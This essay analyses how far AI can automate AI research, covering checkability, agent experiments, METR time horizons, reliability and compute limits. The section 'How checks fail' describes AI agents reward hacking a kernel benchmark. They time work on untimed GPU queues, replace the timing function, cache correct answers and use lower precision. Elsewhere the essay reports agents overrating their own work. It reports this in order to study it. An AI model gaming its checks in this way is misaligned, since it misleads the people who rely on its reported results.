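The table sorts some typical tasks by how people check them. The waits are rough and depend heavily on the size of the model.

| Task | How people check it | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | A timer, and a comparison with the old output | Seconds to minutes |
| Tuning the settings of a training run | A score on examples kept out of training | Minutes to days |
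| Preparing new training data | Benchmark scores of a model trained on it | Days to weeks |
| Designing an ablation | Colleagues' judgment, and sometimes later experiments | Weeks to months |
| Choosing a research direction | Whether it pays off | Years, if ever |

The easiest code to check is a kernel, a small low-level program that does one of the basic calculations in training or running a model. An AI gets a working version and has to write a faster one that gives the same output. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) roughly estimates that better kernels save at least hundreds of millions of dollars a year worldwide, so this work is also valuable.

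Tuning is also easy to score, and computers have done some of it for more than a decade. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) mentions programs such as Auto-WEKA, which in 2013 could choose a learning method and its settings by trying many combinations. These programs searched among options that people had listed in advance, and people still did the rest of the research. So AI can take over an entire category of checkable work without automating research as a whole.

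To test new training data, a laboratory has to train one model with it and another without it. Developers also build practice tasks with automatic scoring for their models to learn from. It isn't easy to tell whether these tasks are any good, and somebody has to check the scoring too.

An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to see whether that part mattered. A computer can run and score an ablation, but the score doesn't show whether it was the right experiment or whether another comparison is missing. For example, a researcher who trains a model on easy passages first should probably train another on hard passages first. Otherwise she won't know whether starting with easy passages helps or whether any sorted order would do.

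Research directions are even harder to check, because when one fails, the idea may have been bad or it may have needed computing power that nobody had yet.

### Why a cheap check helps twice

In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that easy checks help AI both in training and on the job. In training, developers can reward attempts that pass, as they do in mathematics. On the job, the AI can run the check itself, see what is broken and try again.

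Mistakes do much less damage when an agent can check its work as it goes. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't notice its mistakes, it has about a 0.6% chance of finishing the job without any. If a test catches every mistake and the agent can redo the step, it needs only about 105 attempts on average to complete all 100 steps.

The agent can often write the tests too. Greenblatt describes having an AI build a set of tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. Several AIs can write separate sets, so that one bad test doesn't ruin the project. An agent that noticed and repaired all its mistakes could in principle work on a job of any length. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of task length on this kind of work to be easier than the last, and he thinks this has already begun.

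In his experience, AI does far better on tasks it can check for itself than on tasks that only its developers can check during training. He sees a much smaller gap between tasks that only developers can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If he is right, forecasters who look only at whether developers can score a task in training will predict that AI can do it well sooner than it actually can.

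An agent also has to be much more reliable before people can use its work if that work is slow or expensive to check. METR (2026) notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because failures are damaging and hard to spot.

Greenblatt makes his strongest claims only about software tasks that are cheap to check and need no new ideas. In March 2026 he guessed that the length at which AI could complete half of these tasks was somewhere between a month and several years of human work. That was about 20 times the length for METR's set of tasks, when he had expected about four times. He thought AI was reliable only on much shorter tasks.

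### What happened when Greenblatt tried it

Greenblatt wrote software to coordinate AI agents and gave it two programming projects, each of which would take between 3 and 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to build and how to measure it, then left the agents mostly alone.

He estimates that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In some respects, one project came close to or beat a large commercial program, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. Both had poor code. The agents often worked on the wrong thing or decided too early that they had finished, and he had to remind them to tidy up. These mistakes did limited damage because the agents kept testing and improving their programs.

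He also gave the agents an AI research task that was just as easy and cheap to check. They made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in a few days to just over a week, at most about a tenth of what they had achieved in software. They were bad at finding good ideas, choosing between them and deciding how long to spend on each. They mostly made small adjustments and wasted a lot of time waiting for runs to finish.

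All three tasks were easy to check, so checkability can't explain the difference. The need for ideas probably explains much of it. The research task also started from something experts had already optimised, so few easy improvements remained. Greenblatt's estimates should partly allow for this because they are in human time, and a person would also have progressed slowly.

This evidence is thin because only one of the tasks was AI research, and Greenblatt hasn't said what any of the tasks were, so nobody else can check his estimates. He describes working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which are older than the Opus 5 that Anthropic tested on olympiad problems. But he ran into similar trouble when he tried to automate small AI safety projects. The agents could do pieces of work that would take a person a day to a few weeks, and the biggest obstacle was poor judgment, including a tendency to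 rate work as good when it wasn't.

Over the same period he nearly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. By full automation he means that a company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. He raised his estimate partly because of the software results, but also because recent models had exceeded his expectations and he expected developers to train their next models with much more computing power. He calls his numbers unstable.

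### Long jobs made of short ones

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, provides better documented evidence. An AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output. *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls this nearly perfect, but under its strict rule a task is unsolved if even one test fails.

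When MirrorCode came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 had the best solve rate, 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Some models may have seen the original programs in training, but they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised.

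Measuring these jobs by the weeks a human would need may overstate their difficulty. One reader of The Epoch Brief objected that most of the programs consist of many small standard functions, so the AI never has to do anything very difficult at any one time.

A thought experiment makes this objection precise. The project has an unlimited supply of engineers, but each must leave after *T* hours of work. How small can *T* be if the team is still to finish? For a job like gotree, each newcomer could pick a failing test, see what the original program does, fix that one thing and run the other tests to check that nothing else broke. Perhaps nobody would need to stay longer than a few days, even if one engineer alone would need months. The result would probably be messy, with mistakes wherever the tests didn't reach. Greenblatt's agents also produced poor code.

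Getting months of work done overnight is useful to a laboratory even if the work came in small pieces. But if AI succeeded because the jobs divide so well, it will do less well on jobs that are hard to divide. Moving training code to a new chip can be split into many small repairs. Working out why a model has stopped improving is harder to split, because each clue determines where to look next, and a newcomer would have to absorb everything the previous person had learned.

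### How checks fail

Reward hacking is when an AI raises its score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. It happens even when the score comes from a timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark for kernels, reports rejecting 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total, for various kinds of cheating.

One trick relies on the fact that a graphics chip can keep several queues of work, and the benchmark timed only some of them. Suppose a calculation takes 2 milliseconds, but sending it to a queue takes only 0.1. If the agent's code sends the calculation to an untimed queue, the timer stops after 0.1 milliseconds and the kernel looks 20 times faster, even though the answer still takes 2 milliseconds to arrive.

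The developers caught 100 kernels that did this. Another 134 replaced the timing function with one that reported a shorter time, and 67 stored the right answer during the correctness test and returned it during the speed test. The most common trick, used in 259 kernels, was to calculate with less precise numbers and convert the result so that it passed. Timing code is easy, but making a timer that the developers could trust took a lot of work. They found the cheating by running extra checks on the code and having a language model read it, and they can't count any cases that both methods missed.

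A score can also mislead without any cheating. Suppose a researcher tries 100 settings that are all equally good, and luck moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of the 100 will look about one point better than it really is. If she keeps it and tries another 100 variations, she may spend weeks selecting lucky scores without finding a real improvement.

The usual defence is to keep some tests hidden. *SpecBench* (2026) counts a programming agent's change as reward hacking if it improves the score on public tests but not on hidden ones. MirrorCode hides about a third of its tests because, as Epoch AI points out, an agent that could see them all could write a table of the right answers. Hidden tests lose their value, though, if developers keep choosing whichever version does best on them.

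Selecting AI agents by score doesn't always make them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly rewrites the software around an AI research agent and selects versions by score. Its developers worried that this would favour agents that inflate their scores, so they kept the signal the agent worked towards separate from the score used to select it. Later versions cheated less on 38 kernel problems that weren't used in selection, but the developers don't know which rewrites reduced the cheating.

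Even an accurate score from a small experiment can mislead researchers about a large one. In an invented example, the usual training recipe has an error of 3.0 in a small run, and every tenfold increase in computing power cuts it by 10%. A new recipe starts at 2.9 but improves by only 8% each time. The new recipe is still ahead with ten times the computing power, at 2.67 against 2.70, but falls behind with a hundred times, at 2.45 against 2.43. Training on easier passages first could plausibly follow this pattern, if it gives a model a good start that matters less in a longer run.

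Greenblatt gives speeding up full-size training runs as an example of work that looks checkable but is expensive to check. Engineers can save time by letting parts of a run proceed without waiting for one another, but this may make the model slightly worse. They need an expensive experiment to know for certain whether it does.

### Has progress sped up outside mathematics and programming?

If cheap checks drive fast progress, AI progress should have sped up most in the fields that have them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of progress on four measures of AI ability. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and compared how well each curve predicted the later results.

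Progress had sped up on three of the four measures: METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and Epoch AI's general index, which combines many tests. Drawing separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and for other models gave the best prediction. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. They arrived in 2024, when developers were also using more reinforcement learning, so the study can't isolate one cause.

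On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best. WeirdML tests whether models can write working machine learning code, which is part of AI research. A computer scores this test too, so the lack of a speed-up doesn't show what happens on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML's unusual conditions may explain the result, since a model gets only five attempts and can't use outside tools. That would fit Greenblatt's argument, because five attempts leave little room to find and fix mistakes. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the researchers could have missed a change.

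The study therefore can't show whether progress has sped up outside mathematics and programming. All three measures that showed a speedup rely heavily on those fields, and good measures of anything else are scarce. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* explains that researchers need benchmarks they can run quickly and automatically, which limits them to tidy tasks with clear endings. Greenblatt's impression is that AI's judgment is improving substantially more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks, but no benchmark of comparable length exists to test this.

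### The part that resembles a game

AI research looks most like a game once somebody has decided what to change and what counts as better. An agent can then write the code, run it, read the score and try again. In a July 2026 talk, *the era of (auto) research*, Elie Bakouch described agents that tried to set records for training a model quickly. They proposed ideas, sent jobs to a computing cluster and read the training logs to see whether they had a record. The models found the task harder when only novel ideas counted.

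Before AI could write much code, coding and debugging probably limited the pace of AI research because they took up so much of researchers' time. They limit it less as AI takes them over. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Reviewing a research result takes more than reading the code. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run. Nine systems could run the whole research loop. Only one of those, a system that predates agents built on language models, had a check inside the loop that outsiders had validated.

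Anthropic has rated its own research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works with little or no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, by August 2026 Claude was doing at least large chunks of the task in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work had reached level 5. That level would require Claude to identify the problem as well as solve it.

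Greenblatt thinks that not much of current AI research is clearly both cheap to check and doable without new ideas. His examples of such work include writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact description, building internal tools and testing different prompts. If this work took up a third of researchers' time and AI cut that time to zero, research would go 1.5 times faster, and then something else would limit its pace.

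The gain could be larger if researchers changed how they work. With agents far better than people at checkable tasks, a laboratory might get more of its progress from huge numbers of very small experiments. Redwood Research also argues, less speculatively, that much of today's progress comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre judgment would already speed it up a lot. Greenblatt thinks moderate improvements in judgment could make AI resemble such engineers. People would still supply the ideas, but agents might do months of work on a project by themselves.

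## Task length and reliability

Forecasters usually use the length of the tasks AI can complete to judge how close it is to doing months of work by itself. The best-known measurements are METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A task has to be a single job. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up.

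### How METR measures a horizon

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If two attempts take two hours and eight hours, the task's length is √(2 × 8), or four hours, so one very slow attempt matters less than it would in an ordinary average. An AI agent tries each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed by cheating.

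Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

*P* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. For METR's original tasks, β averaged about 0.6.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. The curve gives it a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Setting *P* to 0.8 puts *t* 2.3 doublings below *h*, so the model's 80% horizon is about a fifth of four hours, or 48 minutes.

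METR times people who are new to each project, much like freelancers or recent hires. Someone who already knew the code would usually be faster. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do whatever an experienced researcher does in four hours.

### From minutes to a working week

The first four rows of the table come from METR's January 2026 update. The last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

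| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

(In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which cut recent models' values by up to 20%. The January figures don't include the correction.)

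In the January data, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The recent rates depend on the choice of tasks. METR had just added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53 others, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's newest measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for task length.

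AI did worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The time horizon of a working week therefore applies to well-defined work with a clear score.

### How far to trust the numbers

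A model's horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and METR needs tasks that the model fails in order to measure it. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on only five of those and estimated the length of the rest. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell from the data whether the model's horizon is 20 hours or 200. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

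The human times are uncertain too. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) suggests that a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

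The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't change the growth rate. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would also distort the growth rate.

Doubling the length of tasks AI can complete may also be easier at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models progressed through this easier range in 2023 and 2024, so growth rates that include those years may overstate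 AI's progress.

Measuring from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, avoids the easy stretch. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every 3.4 months. The confidence interval for the 12-hour figure puts the doubling time between 2.1 and 4.8 months. Four months is a reasonable round figure for software, and it is more reliable for forecasting than any single horizon.

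### Is software unusually fast?

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons for other kinds of work. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, science questions, contest programming and ordinary software, and these horizons had been doubling every two to six months.

Agents that operated ordinary computer programs by clicking and typing had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. These horizons grew at a similar rate, so the agents were about two years behind. Some of the difficulty was simply in aiming the mouse. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate clicks.

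Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly. The time it could drive between failures doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. Each nine of reliability requires a tenfold cut in failures, which is 3.3 doublings and would take about 5.5 years at this rate. Karpathy's two years per nine would mean a doubling every seven months, but he was remembering the years up to 2022, so the two figures may describe different periods. If METR's rate for Tesla is the better guide, a lab that needs two more nines and improves at the same pace would wait 11 years instead of four.

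The study's data are weak in several ways. Many benchmarks publish only a model's overall score, which isn't enough to fit both *h* and β, so METR assumed β was 0.6. Many also lack data on how long humans take to do the tasks. For one mathematics contest, a METR researcher who had taken it four times estimated how long contestants should spend on each question.

Length doesn't always predict difficulty either. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't need many more steps than one about a short video. Similarly, a research project that lasts a month because a training run takes a month isn't necessarily harder than one that lasts a day.

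Driving was the only field METR measured outside benchmarks, which is a larger problem for choosing a reference domain. Developers can easily train models on tasks like those in benchmarks, and people may also tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. METR's comparison therefore can't show whether Tesla's system improved slowly because driving is hard or because real work is harder than benchmarks. If most of the difference comes from using benchmarks, the pace of automating AI research may be closer to Tesla's than the software figures suggest, because AI research is also real work.

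The tasks METR added later partly test this, since they include open-ended work. But METR points out that the date of full automation depends on the last skills AI acquires, and few benchmarks measure the skills where AI is weakest.

### From half the time to 99%

A 50% success rate would be useless in a car. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a graph with such a low bar doesn't address reliability at all, and that Mythos would leave many of METR's tasks unsolved if the bar were 80% or 95%.

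METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the estimate. If faulty scoring made 1% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect model would only just reach 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed very similar trends. This still leaves open how far the 99% horizon is behind them.

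A simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord gives an answer. It treats a long task as a chain of steps that all have to succeed, with the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of the task. The chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is again the 50% horizon. A task twice as long as the horizon amounts to two such tasks in a row, so the chance of success is 25%. A task half as long as the horizon has a 71% chance. For 99% success, *t* has to be *h* × log₂(1/0.99), or about *h*/69.

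The table applies this to a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours. The last two columns show how long the horizon at each success rate would take to reach 40 hours if growth continued at the rate of software or of Tesla's driving system.

| Success rate | Horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 20 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 0 | none | none |
| 80% | 13 hours | 1.6 | 7 months | 2.7 years |
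| 90% | 6 hours | 2.7 | 11 months | 4.5 years |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 6.1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 99.9% | 3.5 minutes | 9.4 | 3 years | 16 years |

After the first nine of reliability, each further nine takes about 3.3 more doublings, much as in Karpathy's "march of nines". That takes about 13 months if the doubling time is four months, and about 5.5 years if it is 20 months. A forecaster who thinks AI research will need high reliability therefore doesn't have to expect it to take as long as driving.

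### Why the real gap is wider

Ord's model puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured gap is wider. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's original figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5 to 1. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's February 2026 estimates were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%, a ratio of about 14 to 1.

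One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had failed at random at a constant rate, most of these tasks would have had mixed results.

Such differences widen the gap. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes ten times as often per hour on half of its tasks as on the other half, and each half follows Ord's formula by itself. Averaged over all the tasks, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon instead of a third, and the 99% horizon is about 1/98 of it instead of 1/69. The hard tasks cause failures even at short lengths, while the easy tasks keep the 50% horizon long.

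METR's logistic curve allows for a wider gap. With β at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, or 7.7 doublings behind. Those doublings would take about 2.6 years at four months each, or 13 years at 20 months each. But the curve is unreliable if extended much further. The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 99% horizon of about nine seconds, which mostly reflects how poorly a curve fitted to long tasks can describe rare failures on short ones.

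In Ord's model, one mistake ruins the task, so the gap could also be narrower where an agent can test and repair its own work, as Greenblatt's agents did.

### How many nines does research need?

People aren't highly reliable on many of these tasks either. They completed only 72% of the tasks in OSWorld. In research, it matters most whether anyone notices the failures. METR's time horizons don't measure this, because an agent that admits it failed gets the same score as one that confidently submits a wrong answer.

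If someone notices every failure, the agent only has to try again after each one. With a chance *p* of success each time, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. If every attempt had these chances of success, the tasks would take 2.2 and 2.9 attempts on average.

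Suppose a researcher needs 20 minutes to inspect each attempt at a job that would take her three hours to do herself. With a 46% success rate, she spends about 43 minutes on average to get a successful result. She saves time at any success rate above 11%, provided the computing power is cheap, so work like this doesn't need even 90% reliability.

Retries help less when some tasks are beyond the agent, and someone has to decide when to stop retrying. If every task had a 50% chance of success, four attempts would complete 94% of them. If the agent instead always succeeded on a third of tasks, always failed on another third, and had a 50% chance on the rest, much like GPT-5, it would still average 50% on the first attempt. But four attempts would complete only 65% of the tasks, and no number of attempts would complete more than two-thirds.

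Failures that nobody notices are more expensive. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work by OpenAI's agents can look finished and still contain mistakes that people have to put a lot of effort into correcting. Let *c* be the share of failures that a check catches, and suppose the check never rejects good work. The share of accepted results that are wrong is then

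(1 − p)(1 − c) / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

The next table shows what this means for a project that builds on 20 accepted results. The catch rates are invented, and the calculation treats errors as independent.

| Agent's success rate | Failures caught | Accepted results that are wrong | Chance that at least one of 20 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | none | 54% | almost certain |
| 46% | 90% | 10.5% | 89% |
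| 46% | 99% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 90% | 90% | 1.1% | 20% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.1% | 2% |

When the check catches 90% of failures, improving it to 99% helps about as much as improving the agent's reliability from 46% to 90%. A laboratory can therefore improve its results through better checking as well as better agents. To keep the chance of a bad result among the 20 down to about 2%, the agent and check together need to be roughly 99.9% reliable. If the check catches 99% of failures, the agent needs to be only about 90% reliable, compared with 99.9% if there is no check.

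The calculation overstates the value of checks that share the agent's blind spots. If an agent misunderstands what "easy" means in the experiment on easier passages and then writes the test for its own code, the test will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A second agent built on the same model may misunderstand it the same way. Such checks could miss almost all mistakes like this, even if they catch nearly every ordinary bug.

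Under Ord's model, if progress matched the rate seen in software, an agent that now completes week-long tasks half the time would complete them 90% of the time in about 11 months and 99.9% of the time in about three years. A laboratory with a good way to check the agent's work could accept 90% reliability, and so could use the agent about two years earlier than a laboratory that needs 99.9% because it has no such check.

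The real difference may be larger, because METR measured the four-month doubling time mostly on tasks that a computer can score. As Witkin points out, METR itself says its tasks involve no other agents, seldom limit resources and rarely penalize mistakes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims that AI's 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. AI may therefore need more nines of reliability for research that is hard to check than for software, and may also gain each nine more slowly.

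## The cost of experiments

A research agent that never made a mistake would still have to wait for its experiments to run, and every laboratory has a limited number of chips. Experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory uses to test ideas, could hold back AI research even if AI did all the thinking. How much it would hold research back depends on how much compute each trial needs and on whether more or better researchers can make do with fewer trials.

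### What one trial costs

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of a training run by dividing the number of calculations it needs by the number a chip does in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. The chip it uses can do at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The paper assumes that most training achieves 15–35% of this rate and that the chip costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

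If chips run at 25% of their peak speed and cost $2.25 an hour, a small training run of 10²⁰ calculations takes about 112 chip-hours and costs about $250. A run a million times larger, roughly frontier scale in 2024, costs about $250 million.

The table compares these runs with trials in other fields. The figures for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player online game, come from Ma and Wang's *Build, Don't Play* (2026), with computing priced at the same $2.25 an hour.

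| One trial | Time | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Hearthstone game | 4 to 5 thousandths of a second on one processor core | 0.03 cents, including the learning |
| Real Hearthstone game | up to half an hour | a player's time |
| Real mile of driving | 2.4 minutes at 25 miles an hour | use of a car and, in testing, a driver |
| Small training run | 14 hours on 8 chips | $250 |
| Large training run | three months on 50,000 chips | $250 million |

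The researcher who wants to start with easier passages could train each of her two small models three times for about $1,500. A single test at the largest scale would cost as much as a million small runs, so she has to hope the small result holds at that scale.

A mile of driving is cheap compared with a training run, but engineers learn nothing from most miles because serious mistakes are rare. Almost every training run that finishes produces a score, so AI researchers learn more from each run than driving engineers do from each mile.

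### Where the computing power goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6% of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai, which spent $216 million over a year, and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax, which spent $141 million.

Much of the remaining spending went to experiments, and some went to generating training data and to models that the companies never released. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and people stop to debug them, so they probably account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending.

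These budgets are growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. But automated AI researchers also run on chips, so running them leaves less computing for their experiments.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. That share may have started out tiny, and laboratories publish almost nothing about it. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will eventually use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% to run its AI researchers. So even in a scenario known for very fast progress, experiments use several times as much compute as the AIs that design them.

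### A ceiling on what labour can do

Economists describe the trade-off between labour and computing power with a production function:

X = (aCʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ)^(1/r)

*X* is research output, *C* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour, whether human or AI. All three start at 1, so *L* = 10 means ten times today's labour. The number *a* sets how much compute matters at the start. If *a* is 0.5, increasing compute by 1% raises output by about 0.5%.

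The number *r* sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other. At *r* = 1, either could do the whole job. Below zero, research needs both, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. (The elasticity of substitution used earlier for code and review is 1/(1 − *r*), so an elasticity of 0.25 is the same as *r* = −3.)

Suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows without limit. Because *r* is negative, *L*ʳ shrinks towards zero. For example, *L*⁻¹ is 1/*L*. The labour term disappears, and output approaches

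X = a^(1/r) × C

With *a* = 0.5 and *r* = −1, this is 1/0.5, so even unlimited labour can only double output. The next table shows results for three values of *r*. The median estimate of *r* from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is −0.155.

| Research labour | r = −1 | r = −0.5 | r = −0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
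| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 3.8 | 13 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 88 |

The dispute about compute is largely about *r*. Forecasters who agree that AI will supply a thousand times as much research labour could expect research output to double or to rise thirteenfold, depending on the value of *r* they assume.

The three columns hardly differ in the first row, so no one can tell from ordinary experience which is right. Doubling the staff raises output by 33% at *r* = −1 and by 40% at *r* = −0.155. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse, with a tenth as many researchers, and say that AI progress would probably slow dramatically. By this formula, output would fall to between 18% and 29% of its present level for every value of *r* in the table, so the thought experiment doesn't show how much extra labour would help.

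The ceiling also depends on *a*. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company spends its money efficiently, each input's effect matches its share of research spending. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay. If compute accounted for the other two-thirds, the ceilings would fall to 1.5, 2.25 and about 14.

The ceiling is a multiple of *C*, so it rises in direct proportion to the number of chips. A laboratory that triples its experiment compute every year also triples its ceiling every year, even at *r* = −1. The formula limits how much software progress can speed up while the supply of chips stays fixed.

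### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, that would suggest compute can replace labour.

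Measured this way, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes *r* about 0.6. Labour and compute would then replace each other easily, and output would have no upper limit.

But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best ones, and those keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, based on how many frontier-sized runs a company's research compute could support. These runs have become more expensive relative to researchers' wages, because models have grown faster than chips have become cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

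The AI Futures median corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, between the two estimates.

The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and some of the pay figures come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The report's figures were $3 billion for training models and $1 billion for research, but Epoch AI says it isn't clear what they cover. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research and development as on final training runs.

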